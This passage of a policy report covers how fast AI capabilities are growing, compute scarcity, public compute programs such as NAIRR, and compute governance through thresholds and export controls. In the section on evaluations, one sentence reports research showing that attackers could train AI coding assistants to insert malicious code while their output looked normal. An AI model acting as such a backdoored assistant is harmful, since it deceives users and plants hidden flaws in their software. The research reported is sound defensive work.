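Time horizons have since grown much faster than either the old trend or the forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027.

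All this happened while labs were complaining that they couldn't get enough compute. This could mean that scarcity hardly matters, that it delays progress, or that it pushes labs toward efficiency.

Part of the acceleration may come from how METR measures it. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks.

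Work inside companies is also messier than test tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons and slower growth. In October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of about three hours, not 27. But the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of the tasks they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

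The faster progress also coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI found improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. Reinforcement learning and inference compute increased at the same time, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain the jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

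The best evidence against a strict link between growth in compute and growth in AI capabilities comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR also saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

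But compute could be important even if its growth didn't speed up. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute grew more than fivefold in 2025, and the AI systems that sped up Anthropic's research ran on that compute. Nobody has observed a leading lab's models keep improving at the same pace after its compute stopped growing.

A shortage can also cause a real delay that is too small to notice. Suppose a lab always has 20 percent less compute than it wants, which is about the size of the gap that chip suppliers reported. If its compute quadruples every year, it reaches each level

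12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(4) = 1.9 months

late. That delay stays the same from year to year, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to reveal it. The labs' complaints and their rapid progress are therefore compatible. A slower growth rate does more damage, because the delay keeps increasing. A lab whose compute triples every year instead of quadrupling needs 3.8 years for a 64-fold increase instead of 3, and falls further behind after that.

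Scarcity has also encouraged efficiency, as DeepSeek's work shows, but labs have mostly used the compute they saved to do more. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, many of the largest efficiency gains themselves depend on growing compute. AI researchers might make progress less dependent on it, and the acceleration at Anthropic is an early sign that they can speed up research. They will face a harder test when the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, which could happen by 2028 if those labs keep quadrupling their compute.

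## Policy records: how governments share out and control scarce compute

If a few labs keep increasing their share of the world's chips, everyone else's access will increasingly depend on government decisions. Governments already pay for computing time for researchers and small companies, and some use the chip industry's reliance on a few suppliers to limit who can build powerful AI. Budgets, award lists and statutes are reliable evidence of what governments decided but much weaker evidence of results, because an agency can count the hours it hands out more easily than it can learn what would have happened without them.

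### How much public compute there is

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found examples of governments running general-purpose supercomputers, building machines specifically for AI, funding networks of smaller centers, and helping users pay for private cloud services.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024. It offers time on existing federal machines, along with services that companies donate. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* put the initial capacity as equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, comparing chips at 16-bit precision. On Epoch AI's 8-bit measure, the total would be closer to 2,000. Nearly nine-tenths of the capacity came from Summit, a supercomputer due to retire that October, and researchers in other sciences were using the same machines. By mid-2024, AI projects had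 received enough time for 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train V3. All the machines running at full speed could do that many in about ten days.

Newer machines have since joined the pilot. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,360 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and about 900 A100s, which are roughly a third as fast. Together these equal about 1,650 H100e, and the older GPUs on the list add little.

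The other programs are harder to total, but some of their hardware can be compared with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025:

| Program | Hardware counted | H100e | Relative to OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR pilot | H100-class chips and A100s, January 2026 | 1,650 | 0.1 percent |
| UK: AI Research Resource | the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol, 5,448 chips | 5,400 | 0.3 percent |
| EU: AI factories | the JUPITER machine in Jülich, about 24,000 chips | 24,000 | 1.4 percent |
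| India: AI mission | one tender for 3,850 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs | 4,800, if the GPUs match an H100 | 0.3 percent |

OpenAI's fleet could do in about eight hours what the NAIRR chips can do in a year. The European, British and Indian rows cover only part of each program, and JUPITER also serves climate science and other fields. The Indian tender figure comes from *Sovereign AI* (2025), which gives the mission's budget as 10,372 crore rupees, or about $1.2 billion. That budget must also fund Indian AI models and safety work.

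Donations make the American total less predictable. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park promised NAIRR one million H100-hours, equal to 114 chips running for a year. But in January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause." Chip rents were starting to climb at the time, which may be a coincidence. Still, a program that relies on donated compute is likely to receive less when donors can sell everything they have.

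### Who gets time on the machines

NAIRR is open to researchers and teachers at US-based universities, nonprofits and government bodies, and when it began it also admitted startups with federal grants. Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages that explains the project and calculates how much compute it needs. At least two reviewers assess it. A committee with members from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines and may grant less compute than requested. Applicants hear within three months, and those who succeed wait another one to three weeks for access. They have 12 months to use their computing time, and they must make the results public.

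People who can't yet estimate their needs can ask for a short trial on one machine, which takes about two weeks to approve. Projects that run out of time can request a supplement, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The EU's AI factories grew out of supercomputing centers, and they give free computing time to startups and small companies as well as academics. Supercomputers traditionally run jobs from a queue, which suits training runs, but a startup with customers needs chips available at any hour. *AI Factories* (2025) describes a choice between turning the centers into full public clouds and having them specialize in accelerated computing while other clouds serve users. India avoids the queue where it gives out vouchers for commercial clouds, but a voucher is only useful if the cloud has chips to rent.

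Requests for NAIRR time have far exceeded supply. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first call drew more than 150 requests. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first 35 awards that May, though some of the other applicants may have received time later. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, one of the pilot's nonprofit partners, reports that researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year. The roughly 3,500 Nvidia GPUs on the January 2026 list could supply about 31 million hours a year if they ran continuously.

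This comparison is rough because some applicants wanted Summit or a commercial cloud, and applicants who expect the committee to cut their requests have reason to ask for more. The computing time is also free, so requests would exceed supply even if there were plenty of chips for rent. The requests show that academics have uses for more compute, but not how many of those uses would be worth the market price.

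### What evaluations can show

NSF mostly reports how many people the pilot has reached. Its *NAIRR at 2 years* counts more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, and describes a few projects. In one, a team found that attackers could train AI coding assistants to insert malicious code while their output looked normal. These examples show that teams used the compute for real research, but not whether they would have found it elsewhere.

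Even the number of awards can mislead. *After the Award* (2026), a study of ten programs that give academics and nonprofits access to advanced models or compute, points out that an agency's count may include credits nobody could activate, or accounts that researchers can't use with the relevant data. It proposes tracking whether each award leads to regular use and published research.

British officials have similar difficulties. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports interviews with seven organizations that run or fund public computing in the UK, including the government department in charge of the AI Research Resource. Staff at several of them independently said their rules of thumb for sharing out computing time worked fairly well, but that they didn't know how far they were from the best allocation. A machine can also be fully booked while its chips do little work, as with the idle corporate GPUs.

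The program could use its surplus of applicants to test how extra computing time affects research. Reviewers could accept the strongest proposals, reject the weakest and draw lots among those in the middle. If the winners later published more than the losers, or moved into topics that need more compute, the extra computing time would be the likely reason. The test would take almost no extra resources, since the program already has to turn down or cut back many of those proposals.

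### Whether public compute is worth buying

The main case for public compute is that companies underinvest in some kinds of research. Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize studying how large models work and making them safer, open models for neglected diseases or less common languages, and ideas with a high risk of failure. One government purchase can also be cheaper than hundreds of small ones, because a large center gets better prices and its users share technical staff.

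Critics object that public spending on compute ends up with chip sellers and cloud companies. Davies and Vipra take this seriously, especially for vouchers, which can subsidize the companies that already dominate the market. Critics also object that governments buy too little to matter. It is hard to make both objections to the same program. Buying 1,650 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $50 million, a tiny part of Nvidia's revenue, so NAIRR does little to support the company. The subsidy objection is more serious for programs that spend billions.

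Whether NAIRR is too small depends on its purpose. NAIRR can't support a competitor to OpenAI, but most academic papers on foundation models used only one to eight GPUs. 1,650 H100e would give about 400 research groups the equivalent of four H100s each, all year round, which is a big improvement for a group that had four gaming cards.

How much a voucher helps also depends on the state of the market. In late 2024, H100s were available for about $2 an hour and academics mainly lacked money, so a voucher would have solved their problem without taking chips from anyone else. In the spring of 2026, on-demand chips were sold out, and the same voucher would have helped its holder only by displacing another customer or pushing up rental prices. Governments that own machines are protected from this once the machines are running, but they have to order them years ahead and may end up with old chips.

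Gelles and colleagues also warn that compute subsidies may worsen inequality if poorer institutions lack the people and data to use them. NAIRR does not pay salaries. In its first year, 69 percent of requests came from the most research-intensive universities. Researchers at those universities had made up 71 percent of users of older national computing programs, so NAIRR had not yet done much to broaden the mix of institutions. Davies and Vipra recommend providing data, skills and support along with the chips, and attaching conditions to how the chips are used, so that the benefits spread further.

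NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for an operations center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF says the center will coordinate the providers, run the application portal and train users. These tasks don't include buying chips, so capacity will still depend on other budgets and on donors. Earlier proposals for a full NAIRR came to $2.25 billion. NSF also plans state and regional hubs. Its award for ACCESS, the older program that shares out time on many of the same machines, ends in 2027. Allen and Taufer report that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

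### Why compute is a point of control

Governments can also use compute to influence what AI developers do. The best-known argument for this is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), which argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other main inputs to AI: data, algorithms and skilled people.

- It is detectable. A large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
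- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so a seller or a government can keep it from someone, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform, and write those numbers into a rule.
- Few companies can supply it. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each dominate one step of production.

Together these properties let a government see who can train large models, direct compute toward uses it favors, and enforce its rules by denying compute to those who break them. Sastry and colleagues warn that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control, and they advise against regulating small-scale computing.

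The evidence from China only partly supports the argument. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's largest data center from satellite images, but it had only a very rough figure for smuggled chips, which are easy to lose track of once a dealer has them. Excluding people from using chips is also harder than it looks, since a customer can use a chip in another country over the internet.

### Thresholds based on training compute

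A training-compute threshold is a number of operations above which a developer has to report a model or take extra precautions. Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody can do that reliably before a model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance with the formula used earlier for DeepSeek's V3. If a company plans to train 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the run will take

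6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

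A medium-sized company could easily afford to reach 10²⁵ operations. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, this would take about 8.5 million chip-hours, or $17 million at $2 per chip-hour. NAIRR's 1,360 newest chips would take about 260 days if nobody else used them.

The compute threshold is a rough proxy, and it gets worse as training becomes more efficient. V3 was one of the best open models of its time, yet it took only a third of the compute that would have triggered the presumption. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year, then in two years about 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that matches one requiring 10²⁵ today. Distillation and longer reasoning during use can also improve a model with little extra training.

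Training compute is also growing. Grok 4, trained in 2025, used about 50 times the EU threshold, and many less advanced models will eventually cross it. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models, while the small models it misses become more capable. Raising the threshold would exclude some of the ordinary models but miss more of the capable ones. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a sensible backstop, but it has to learn about those models some other way.

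The American export rule of November 2026 instead bases its threshold on the capacity a data center offers to certain foreign companies, whatever they do with it, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A center at the limit, equivalent to 758 H100s, could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at DeepSeek's rate, slightly less than the EU threshold. A limit on capacity applies before training starts and doesn't depend on the developer reporting honestly. But it also affects customers who don't intend to train a large model, and a developer could spread its work across several unconnected centers.

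### How scarcity changes the case for control

Scarcity makes control over chips more powerful, because a company that one supplier refuses finds the others fully booked. Each withheld chip therefore causes a longer delay than it would in a market with spare capacity, where the company could rent elsewhere. Anthropic had to pay SpaceX heavily for a large block of chips, and a company under sanctions might not have found one at any price. If rents keep falling, as they began to do in November 2026, this leverage will weaken.

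The same leverage concentrates power, much of it in private companies. During the H100 shortage of 2023 and early 2024, Nvidia decided which customers got chips first, and customers had nobody to appeal to if they thought its decisions were unfair. Governments that use licenses to direct chips gain similar influence over which companies can compete. Public rules and a right of appeal would help, but the supply chain would remain concentrated.

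Scarcity also makes evasion more profitable, because smugglers can charge more for chips that are hard to get legally, and data centers can earn more by not asking who their customers are. Better tracking could offset some of this. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps infeasible. But according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where processors are for US government audits. This makes individual chips easier to detect than Sastry and colleagues could assume in 2024, at least while owners leave the software running.

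Outside safety researchers can't outbid commercial users for compute when it is scarce. Frontier labs ran six of the ten access programs in *After the Award*, so many researchers who want to examine a lab's models depend on that lab for access. NAIRR gives researchers some independence from the labs. Its DeltaAI machine, which has 456 H100s, supports a Northeastern University project that lets researchers study the internal computations of large language models. A government that relies on compute thresholds needs outside researchers to check whether those thresholds separate dangerous models from safe ones.

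### Putting domestic buyers first

In 2025 some members of Congress proposed giving American customers priority for scarce chips. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before getting a license to sell them to China or another "country of concern." Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes this as a right of first refusal. If no American buyer wanted the chips, exports could go ahead as long as the foreign buyer wasn't getting a better price.

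Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort to pass the GAIN AI Act. MacKenzie explained in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that supporters such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that American companies shouldn't have to wait while Nvidia designed new chips for China. According to Mondaq, supporters believed that every advanced chip sold abroad was unavailable for American research and growth, and that startups would get their orders sooner under the act.

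Opponents doubted that there was a shortage at home and feared that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that a right of first refusal spoils negotiations, because foreign buyers who know they can lose any deal at the last minute will offer less. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the bill would also have covered older chips that posed no threat to national security. This objection matters less for the bill's other purpose, securing supply for American buyers, since older chips can use the same scarce memory and packaging as new ones. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop the bill, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, and the administration worried that it would hinder plans to sell American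 chips around the world.

The more chips that would otherwise have gone to China, the more the bill would have helped American buyers. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there, only about 2 percent of its revenue, while it expected to fall roughly 15 percent short of what customers wanted. Redirecting those chips would barely have reduced the shortage. The effect would be larger if Washington allowed more sales. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia, equal to about 8 percent of the compute chipmakers added worldwide in 2025.

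A right of first refusal would also favor buyers with money ready. Hyperscalers and frontier labs could accept nearly any offer, while a university without a budget would gain nothing from being offered chips first. The bill addressed a shortage rather than the unequal access that most academics face.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but the House version didn't include it. By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators were leaving it out. Eastland attributes the omission to a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led with White House support.

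Banks's next attempt, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, whether or not American buyers want them. The House version, as introduced, also gave Congress 30 days to stop certain export licenses, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A House committee approved the House version 42 to 2 in January 2026. Two related bills would require location tracking or similar monitoring for exported chips and restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

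On December 3, 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach all three to the new defense bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. At a hearing that day, Huang told senators that American companies should get the most advanced chips first. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill to that effect. One existing rule still gives American buyers priority by requiring exporters who want to sell H200s to China to show that the United States has enough, but Nvidia has stopped selling them there.
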